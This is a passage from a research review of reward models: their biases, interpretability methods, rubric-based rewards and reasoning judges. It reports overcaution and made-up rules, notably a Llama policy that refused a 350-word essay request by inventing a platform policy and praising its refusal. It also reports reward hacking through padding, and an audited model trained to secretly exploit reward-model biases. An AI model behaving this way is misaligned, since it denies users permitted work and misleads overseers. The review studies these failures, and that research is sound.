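The ten models' rankings all correlated positively with one another but differed a good deal. Whether two models shared a base model explained 27% of the variation in how closely they agreed, though little of that remained once the researchers accounted for the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), isolates the influence of the base model.

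They used psychologists' lists of words about "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success") and "communion" (relationships, as in "friends"), with 54 variations of the prompt. For prompts about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, five of the top ten tokens in Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

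The same split appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to these words before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues compared the two families with the log-ratio that DPO uses as its reward, ln(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the same token. Between any two language models, this log-ratio can serve as the reward that would turn the first into the second. But it is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

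½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

A token whose probability rises from 20% to 40% scores 0.21, while one that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million scores almost zero, despite a log-ratio of 9.2. On this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama is highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

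The researchers trained reward models from both bases on identical comparisons to see whether preference data removes the difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two. Two open reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its values too.

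If the members of an ensemble all started from Llama, they would share this lean, whereas members from different model families would at least disagree. The KL penalty is unlikely to help if the policy and the reward model have the same base, because the reference policy then leans the same way. Christian and colleagues trained no policy against these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's full-length answers is unknown. The evidence is also weaker for answers longer than one token, because the 2025 study searched for high-scoring ones with a gradient-guided method that can miss the best answer. The answers it found showed similar patterns.

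### Changing one thing and rescoring

Single words leave out most of what a policy can vary, such as length, order and tone. To study these, researchers edit one feature of a full answer and see how the score changes. Earlier versions of this method tested a fixed list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose the explanations.

The explainer reads two answers and suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then use DPO to train the explainer to produce suggestions that pass.

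For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. Opening the weaker answer with a plain denial raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, even though the answer still referred later to cattle's wings. Removing the direct opening from the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

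Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed the edits in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of the fixed list's. In a separate test, a judge shown only the explanation and the two answers picked the higher-scoring answer 82% to 92% of the time. The explanations therefore describe known scores well. The test did not check whether they predict scores on new answers, because the explainer had just compared the same two answers.

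From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, He and colleagues identified six possible biases. The model seemed to give higher scores to padding, polished wording, repetition of details the user had supplied, topics beyond the question, more assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. Such precision can be a virtue, but in the researchers' example, nothing in the prompt supports the edited answer's figure of "roughly 80–90% confidence".

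They then tried to train such biases out. They rewrote the rejected answers in ordinary preference pairs to include one of the biases, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. They trained a control model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks of resistance to hacking and bias.

| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
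|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted data added more on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork-V2, which barely changed. It is unclear whether the retraining fixed the six biases it targeted. Most of them concern style, yet none of the three retrained models beat its control in RewardHackBench's style category. General accuracy on another benchmark changed by less than two points. Nobody trained a policy against the retrained models, so it is untested whether policies would stop padding their answers or pad them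 in some new way.

### A score made of readable features

Editing answers can show that a behaviour matters but not how the network arrives at the score. Inside the network, an answer is a list of several thousand numbers. No single number has a clear meaning, because the network stores each concept as a pattern spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, is meant to separate these patterns. It converts the list into a much longer one, sets all but the few largest entries to zero, and learns to rebuild the original list from what is left. Rebuilding from so few entries makes each one, called a feature, more likely to stand for something recognisable. A language model can then name the features, as in Movva's study.

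Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, around such features. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, using the state halfway through a Llama model at the end of each sentence. They then discarded the layers above that point and attached a scoring layer directly to the features. The score is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

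where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its learned weight. In the larger version, this is a sum over about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, one for ethical considerations +0.00071, and one for harmful advice −0.00088.

This structure did not reduce accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a conventional Llama-based reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%.

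Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers. Changing a weight can affect only answers that activate the feature, so this result shows that the feature is active mainly on good answers to safety prompts.

The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. A routine offer to answer further questions is among the texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature. A policy trained against SARM could therefore earn part of its reward for ethics by ending every answer with a polite sign-off, which someone reading the list of weights would not expect. Training may also change what a feature means, because the researchers froze the autoencoder but continued to train the layers that feed it. Naming the features after training, as they did, helps, but a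 policy could shift the meanings again by writing unfamiliar text. The researchers did not train a policy to test this.

### Tracing a score through the layers

A conventional reward model's score can also be broken down exactly, by layer instead of by feature. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the scoring layer multiplies the final total by a list of weights. Multiplying each layer's output by the same weights therefore gives contributions that add up to the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for this and applies it to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers.

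In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the better and the worse answer reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs in both models. These results might suggest that the last few layers determine the reward.

Nadaf checked this by replacing one component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measuring how much the score changed. If large contributors were also important causes, ranking the 64 components by contribution and by this change would give positively correlated rankings. For Skywork-Reward, the rank correlations were −0.45, −0.26 and −0.07 on three types of prompt. For ArmoRM, they were −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward part contributed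 5.6 points, but replacing its output barely changed the score, while replacing the output of the first feed-forward part changed it by 30 points.

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. The intervention of replacing the first layer's output is nearly the same as giving the network a different answer, so a large effect there does not show that the first layer judges quality. The comparison does show that an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what would happen if part of the network changed.

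The software also looks for directions in the reward model's internal state that represent concepts such as agreement or confidence. In Skywork-Reward, adding the agreement direction raised the score by about one point per unit. Adding the confidence or hedging direction raised it slightly less. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so the directions may share some more general quality. Each effect was also about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the scoring weights, as expected if the additions passed almost unchanged to the scoring layer. In that case, the test provides little information beyond the alignment itself.

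Nadaf proposes a much stronger test, in which researchers would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the software to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice, and then train the policy. Nobody has reported running it.

### Working back from the trained policy

One can infer some of what a reward model rewards from the answers of a policy trained against it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward by comparing these answers with those of the reference policy. The method trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set that also contains four reference answers. The network scores each answer, and its probability of choosing one follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with five exponentials in the denominator instead of two. If the trained policy's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability of choosing it is 65%. The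 method needs answers from both policies but no access to the original reward model.

For five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies against the recovered rewards, a step most work of this kind omits. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The recovered reward therefore predicts behaviour under optimisation, at least when training repeats the original conditions.

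To make the recovered reward readable, the researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to it and look for features whose contribution is unusually large on known examples of hacking. They tested this on three kinds of exploit. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 features, which fell into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists according to GPT-4o's descriptions. For an overcautious policy, they found 19 features related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

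These descriptions match the exploits, but a match was likely because the researchers chose the features using labelled examples of each exploit, and GPT-4o named them from text in those same examples. The detection results are more informative. The summed contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward.

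Training against a reward that penalised the flagged features gave further support. In the simulated setting, the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards fell from 1.86 to 0.41. The overcautious policy went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and it refused slightly more of the harmful ones. Using the explanation to improve a policy is stronger evidence for it than a good description of fixed answers. But the method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like.

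Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators can find a model's hidden objective without that knowledge. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the remaining biases, so it had apparently learned the broader aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and probing conversations. The fourth team did not find it, and could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

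The training data contained documents that described the biases, which gave the successful teams an advantage that developers usually lack. When a reward model picks up a bias from people's choices or from its base model, no document describes it. The audit also examined the policy after training, so a developer who relied on such an audit would find the fault only after the policy had learned to exploit it.

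## Can a reward be built from named parts with visible weights?

Developers can avoid much of this detective work by building the reward from named parts in the first place. They choose some attributes, such as accuracy and tone, score every answer on each one, and add up the scores with a weight for each attribute:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

SARM's score has the same form, but its features came out of training and researchers named them afterwards. Here the names come first. Suppose two answers receive these scores out of five, and two developers choose different weights:

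| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B | First developer's weight | Second developer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tone | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

B wins by 4.0 to 3.5 under the first developer's weights, and A wins by 4.1 to 3.6 under the second's. B leads by three points on accuracy, and A leads by two points on each of the other attributes, so if the weights add up to 1, B wins whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.4.

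The weights don't show whether B deserves its 5 for accuracy. They can also be misleading about how much each part matters in practice. If nearly every answer scores 4 for tone, tone will rarely affect which answer scores higher overall, even if its weight is large.

### Scoring the parts

A choice between two whole answers doesn't show which part of the losing answer was bad. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to read answers to factual questions and mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, and the workers agreed with one another more often on the errors than on the comparisons.

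The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy received a relevance reward after each part of a sentence, a factuality reward after each sentence and a completeness reward at the end, each with its own weight. The policy did better on all three types of error than one trained on whole-answer preferences. Changing the weights changed the policy's behaviour, though gains on one reward could come at the expense of another.

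In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested only the effect of giving rewards sentence by sentence. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score. If the score after each of three sentences is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the third sentence earns −0.5. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. The policy learned more from sentence-level rewards because they identified which sentences were toxic.

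Training a reward model for every attribute takes a lot of labelled data. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and bias. It adds the answer's length as a 14th feature and fits one weight per feature to people's choices between answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the weighted sum as the score.

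They then repeated Gao's best-of-N experiment with up to 256 samples and measured the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores as N grew. When the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 rated the attributes, the correlation was 0.93 on both datasets. An ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5 reached 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other, so its gold reward soon stopped following its score.

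Dividing the judgment into parts may not have been the main cause of the improvement. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, each method picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random answer. Claude 2 preferred the compositional model's pick 74% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 59% of the time. Asking Flan-T5 to rate helpfulness gave 71%, so most of the gain came from using a general language model to rate the answers. The remaining three points are within the margin of error.

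The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. Readability has a weight of +0.18 when GPT-3.5 rates the attributes but −0.12 when Flan-T5 does, as if people disliked readable answers. Flan-T5's weight for "easy to understand", a very similar attribute, is +0.12, so the two nearly cancel, and an answer that is one standard deviation better on both gains only 0.004. When attributes overlap, their combined effect can predict people's choices well even though the separate weights are misleading.

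### Weights that depend on the prompt

Tone matters more in a letter of condolence than in an answer about tax, so no single set of weights suits every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. ArmoRM scores the same 19 attributes on every prompt, but a small "gating" network uses the prompt to set their weights. No weight is negative, and they add up to 1. With the answers in the earlier table, such a network could use the first developer's weights for the tax question and the second's for the letter.

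ArmoRM learns its attribute scores from ratings instead of choices between answers. A choice records only which answer was better, so it would not distinguish a pair rated 1 and 5 from a pair rated 2 and 3. The researchers then train the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the rest of the model fixed.

Most attribute scores rise with verbosity, so adding them up would reward long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of its verbosity score from each attribute's score, with the multiple set so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average for answers like those in the dataset, but a policy may learn to write answers for which the correction is too small.

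ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its main network and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Using readable attributes therefore did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not report training a policy against ArmoRM, so the result is little evidence about overoptimisation. ArmoRM is also only partly transparent, because anyone can read the weights for a given prompt but cannot see why the gating network, which has three hidden layers, produced them.

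### A reward simple enough to calculate by hand

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reproduce the effects of a large reward model with a short formula, a method they call reverse reward engineering. For open-ended questions, their reward is

(number of words / 100) × share of three-word sequences that are distinct × relevance to the question.

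A retrieval model, normally used to find documents that match a query, measures relevance. With length counted in hundreds of words, a 200-word answer with 90% distinct sequences and a relevance of 0.8 gets a reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If padding it to 400 words lowers those figures to 50% and 0.6, the reward falls to 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.20. For questions that GPT-4 classifies as having a definite answer, the formula drops length and rewards similarity to a reference answer.

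Kim and Seo trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against four versions of the formula, for up to 5,000 steps. A reward model with 34 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The table shows the rank correlation between the proxy and gold rewards during training, for two training datasets.

| Proxy reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × distinct sequences | 0.05 | 0.63 |
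| Length × distinct sequences × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula, with a separate rule for definite answers | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When a model was trained on word count alone, the gold reward began to fall after only 1,000 to 1,500 steps, which shows that even a fully transparent reward can be overoptimised. The full formula did better because its parts offset one another's weaknesses.

The full formula matched only 59.5% of the preferences in RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM, a trained reward model with 13 billion parameters. Policies trained with the formula were nevertheless competitive. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained on AlpacaFarm data won 37.2% of its comparisons when the formula supplied the reward and 34.1% when UltraRM did. With the Anthropic data, UltraRM led by 28.0% to 23.4%. Training with UltraRM also reduced the AlpacaFarm policy's performance on other language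 tasks, while training with the formula preserved it.

Kim and Seo tested only general helpfulness and warn that the results might differ for safety, reasoning or coding. In longer runs with stronger starting models, the gold reward stopped improving after about 5,000 steps, or 2,000 for the larger model. The formula also sets no upper limit on length, so a policy could still exploit it by writing long responses that stay on topic and avoid repetition.

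### Adding safety rules to an ordinary reward model

Safety policies are easier to divide into named parts than good writing is, because they often state what an answer must or must not contain. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI turned such a policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer apologises, refuses or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of about 20 such features, and the researchers add it to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

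The weights are fitted to synthetic answers ranked according to the policy. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content. The fitting penalises any pair in which the better answer's total reward doesn't exceed the other's by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and the ideal refusal 1, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 3 points to avoid a penalty. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes.

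The researchers trained policies with PPO and judged the answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only when both are high.

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
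| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The benefit over the helpfulness-only policy looks small here, but it was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By an automatic measure, the share of answers without unsafe content rose from 69% to 96% with rule-based rewards and to nearly 100% with human safety data. Compared with human safety data, rule-based rewards led to slightly less safe answers but far fewer needless refusals.

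The first policy trained on human safety data had a worse problem, refusing every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add more refusals as bad answers and retrain, whereas a rule can penalise refusing safe requests directly.

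The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, and policies trained with smaller graders generally refused more safe requests. The total reward is only partly readable, because the helpfulness score still comes from an ordinary reward model. Mu and colleagues say explicit rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, and suggest using human preference data for qualities like coherence.

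### Claude's constitution as 329 criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built the whole reward from named criteria. They started with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. The same criteria apply to every prompt, unlike rubrics written for individual prompts.

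Each criterion covers one behaviour in one direction, so changing its weight has a clear meaning. For example, excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate criteria. Liberal and conservative argument are also separate, so the reward can distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

Many criteria rarely applied to the prompts in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used only the 89 whose scores varied enough between answers or that they planned to adjust. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored answers on these criteria, then used the full constitution to rank the answers by repeatedly picking the best one left. The researchers fitted the weights to about 800 of these rankings per model, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

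A grader can't recognise some behaviours from a single answer. Praise for a poem, for example, may be flattery or may be deserved. To score sycophancy, the grader therefore gets a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, then scores how far the judgment in the original answer had shifted from the one in the second towards what the user wanted to hear.

To steer a model, Gaebler and colleagues changed only a few of the reward's weights. They used the new reward to pick the best answer to each prompt from a prepared pool, then fine-tuned the model on those answers.

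To shift political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse. Another language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like the resulting answers more. All three models moved in the intended direction, over a range comparable to the differences between existing models. The pools contained answers written to favour one side or the other, so suitable answers were always available to reward. The models also moved on seven groups of topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate, which is stronger evidence that changing the weights shifts political lean.

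Raising the weights on four helpfulness criteria made answers to harmful requests both more helpful and more harmful. This is unsurprising because the researchers had selected requests for which the more helpful answer was less safe. The weights let a developer choose a balance between helpfulness and safety but didn't remove the conflict between them.

The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but raising helpfulness made some of the most conservative models, especially Gemma, more liberal. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed, although some fine-tuned models scored below the originals.

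### Finding and limiting bad preferences

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The fault in Gemma's rankings was visible in the list of weights, whereas in an ordinary reward model someone would have had to suspect it and test for it.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected it by adding a penalty for flattery. They also penalised moving away from the user's opinion merely to seem independent, since a model could otherwise avoid flattery by contradicting everyone. They then had the trained models rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, even on arguments, a type of text left out of training. A stronger penalty reduced the gap further but never removed it. A developer can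 also prevent such faults by requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, which gave similar results.

Another experiment tested whether a rubric can resist a bias that no one has noticed. Models recommended one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name. Women make up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers reversed a growing share of the choices in the preference data that went against gender stereotypes, until every choice matched them. They trained five ordinary reward models on the altered data, refitted the rubric's weights, and used each reward to select answers for fine-tuning.

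With ordinary reward models, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the bias in the data increased. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric, the share changed little in either case. The rubric measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation but not which gender benefits, so its weights cannot directly encode a preference for stereotypes.

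The ordinary reward models trained on 400 altered pairs, while the rubric's weights came from 200 altered pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, so the unaltered data may account for some of the rubric's resistance. Restricting the rubric to named criteria can also exclude good preferences. If people value something that none of the criteria measure, the rubric can learn it only through criteria that happen to correlate with it.

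A rubric also doesn't control behaviour it leaves out, and training may change that behaviour if it happens to accompany a rewarded one. Even 329 criteria can't cover everything a model might do. Grading can also go wrong, so the answer with the lowest sycophancy score may be one that the grader misjudged. Gaebler and colleagues think such errors partly explain why the gap in ratings never closed, and suggest averaging several gradings. As with ensembles, averaging would not remove errors that all the gradings share.

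Gaebler and colleagues' results show that developers can read and adjust this reward, but not that it would withstand strong optimisation, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Their experiments chose from pools of about two to nine answers, whereas Gao's best-of-N experiments used up to 60,000 samples. They also used no reinforcement learning, so no policy could learn to produce answers that the graders overrate.

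### Who should set the weights?

Gaebler and colleagues say their method does not determine which priorities a model should have. Mu and colleagues likewise assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a safety policy, and treated its design as outside the scope of their work.

When the weights are fitted to data, whoever supplied the rankings decides them. In Gaebler's experiments, the rankings came from language models interpreting one company's constitution, and the models disagreed so much that the sign of the sycophancy weight differed between them. A written constitution therefore doesn't determine the weights, even when everyone accepts its text.

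Visible weights do make disagreements more precise. The two developers in the opening example can see that they disagree about whether accuracy should have a weight above 0.4. But they can't work out from the weights who is right. If they average their weights, they get 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which gives both answers 3.8 points. They still need another way to decide, such as a vote, a rule that protects users from false answers, or letting each user choose.

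Treating two political sides equally is also a choice. Equal weights on liberal and conservative arguments may not produce answers that both sides find equally fair, and the midpoint of American politics would not be neutral in most other countries. Changing the weights can correct a political tilt or introduce one. Outsiders could see such a tilt in the reward only if the developer published the weights, and a published constitution may not include them.

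## Does it help if the reward model writes out its reasons?

A list of weights shows how much accuracy counts, but not why an answer got two points out of five for accuracy. A generative reward model can explain the score because it writes an assessment before giving its score or verdict. Scalar reward models, the older kind, output only a number.

Developers hope that having a reward model write an assessment before giving its verdict will make the verdict more accurate and let people read and check the assessment. Each token the model writes takes another pass through the network, so it has more computation for finding, say, a slip in a calculation. That extra computation could improve the verdict even if the text misdescribes how the model reached it.

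### From principles to a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. This reward model first writes principles for judging answers to the given prompt, then critiques each answer against those principles, and finally scores each answer from 1 to 10. Removing the first step lowered the average result on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

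Training has two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate written judgments sampled from existing models. The researchers discarded judgments that favoured the wrong answer, and prompts so easy that every sample was right. They also collected some judgments after telling the model which answer was best. In these, the model sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage uses GRPO. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. Neither stage checks whether the judge's written reasoning is sound.

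A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time, but a generative one can write different principles and critiques on each attempt. Its scores can therefore vary, and developers can add them up. Suppose three attempts give answer A scores of 7, 8 and 6 and answer B scores of 7, 6 and 7. The first attempt is a tie, but A wins 21 to 20 overall. Developers can also use a second network to predict which judgments are correct, and count only the half most likely to be.

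| Judgments sampled | Average result, all counted | Average result, best half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

These gains look larger than they are, because sampling adds randomness that hurts a single judgment. When the model always writes its most likely next token, one judgment scores 69.9. The samples also seem to repeat one another's mistakes, since five independent judges who were each right 68% of the time would be right 81% of the time by majority vote. The network that picks the better half of the critiques is a scalar reward model, so its output doesn't explain why one critique should be trusted over another.

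### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model from the same base on compatible data. It averaged 68.6, only 1.3 points below DeepSeek-GRM's single judgment. The scalar model did better on answers with checkable correctness (66.7 against 59.8) and much worse on the RMB benchmark (57.9 against 69.0). So writing a critique did not by itself make the judge good at checking facts.

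Judges trained to reason at greater length did better. RM-R1 writes its own criteria before it evaluates the answers (*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, 2026). *RM-R1* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter version scored 72.4 on RM-Bench, ahead of a scalar model with 340 billion parameters at 69.5. RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and are not swayed by style. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning and found that the judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the answers they were judging.

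*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) reported the best results yet on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, scalar | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| RM-R1 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 | 78.8 |
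| Qwen3 30B, rewarded for verdicts | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The generative models' lead on RM-Bench comes almost entirely from maths and code. They hardly lead in safety or in chat, where developers most need a learned reward. A case analysis in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify steps, made little difference to factual recall, and sometimes hurt by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning may not explain the whole lead on RM-Bench, because the models also differ in base model and training data.

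Reasoning takes a lot of compute during training because the judge has to assess every answer the policy writes. In experiments at Meta, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring them singly. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out its reasoning only when it isn't confident in an immediate verdict, which cut the tokens it used by 22.5%.

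### Training a policy against a judge that reasons

The Meta experiments also tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some directly and some after written reasoning. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge similarly well on a fixed test set. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did scored 85.9.

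Training policies against judges that didn't reason led to overoptimisation, while training against reasoning judges raised both the proxy and the gold reward. The gold reward climbed especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps.

In the 100 answers the researchers inspected, a Llama policy consistently used a trick it had learned: it refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow essays. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

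The rising gold reward therefore didn't mean better answers. The small judges had learned to reason so much like the gold judge that a policy could find answers that both overrated. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning, agreement was 85.1 and 86.0, but policies trained against them overoptimised in the ordinary way. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Agreement rose from 79.9 with 43 tokens of reasoning to 89.3 with 982, and the judge that wrote least led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote about 200 tokens.

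### Do the reasons decide the verdict?

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training on verdicts alone therefore reinforces many unreliable critiques. To measure the result, Wang and colleagues split experts' explanations of their choices into separate reasons, asked 19 models for five reasons each, and counted how many of the experts' reasons each model found. The best model found only about 40% of them.

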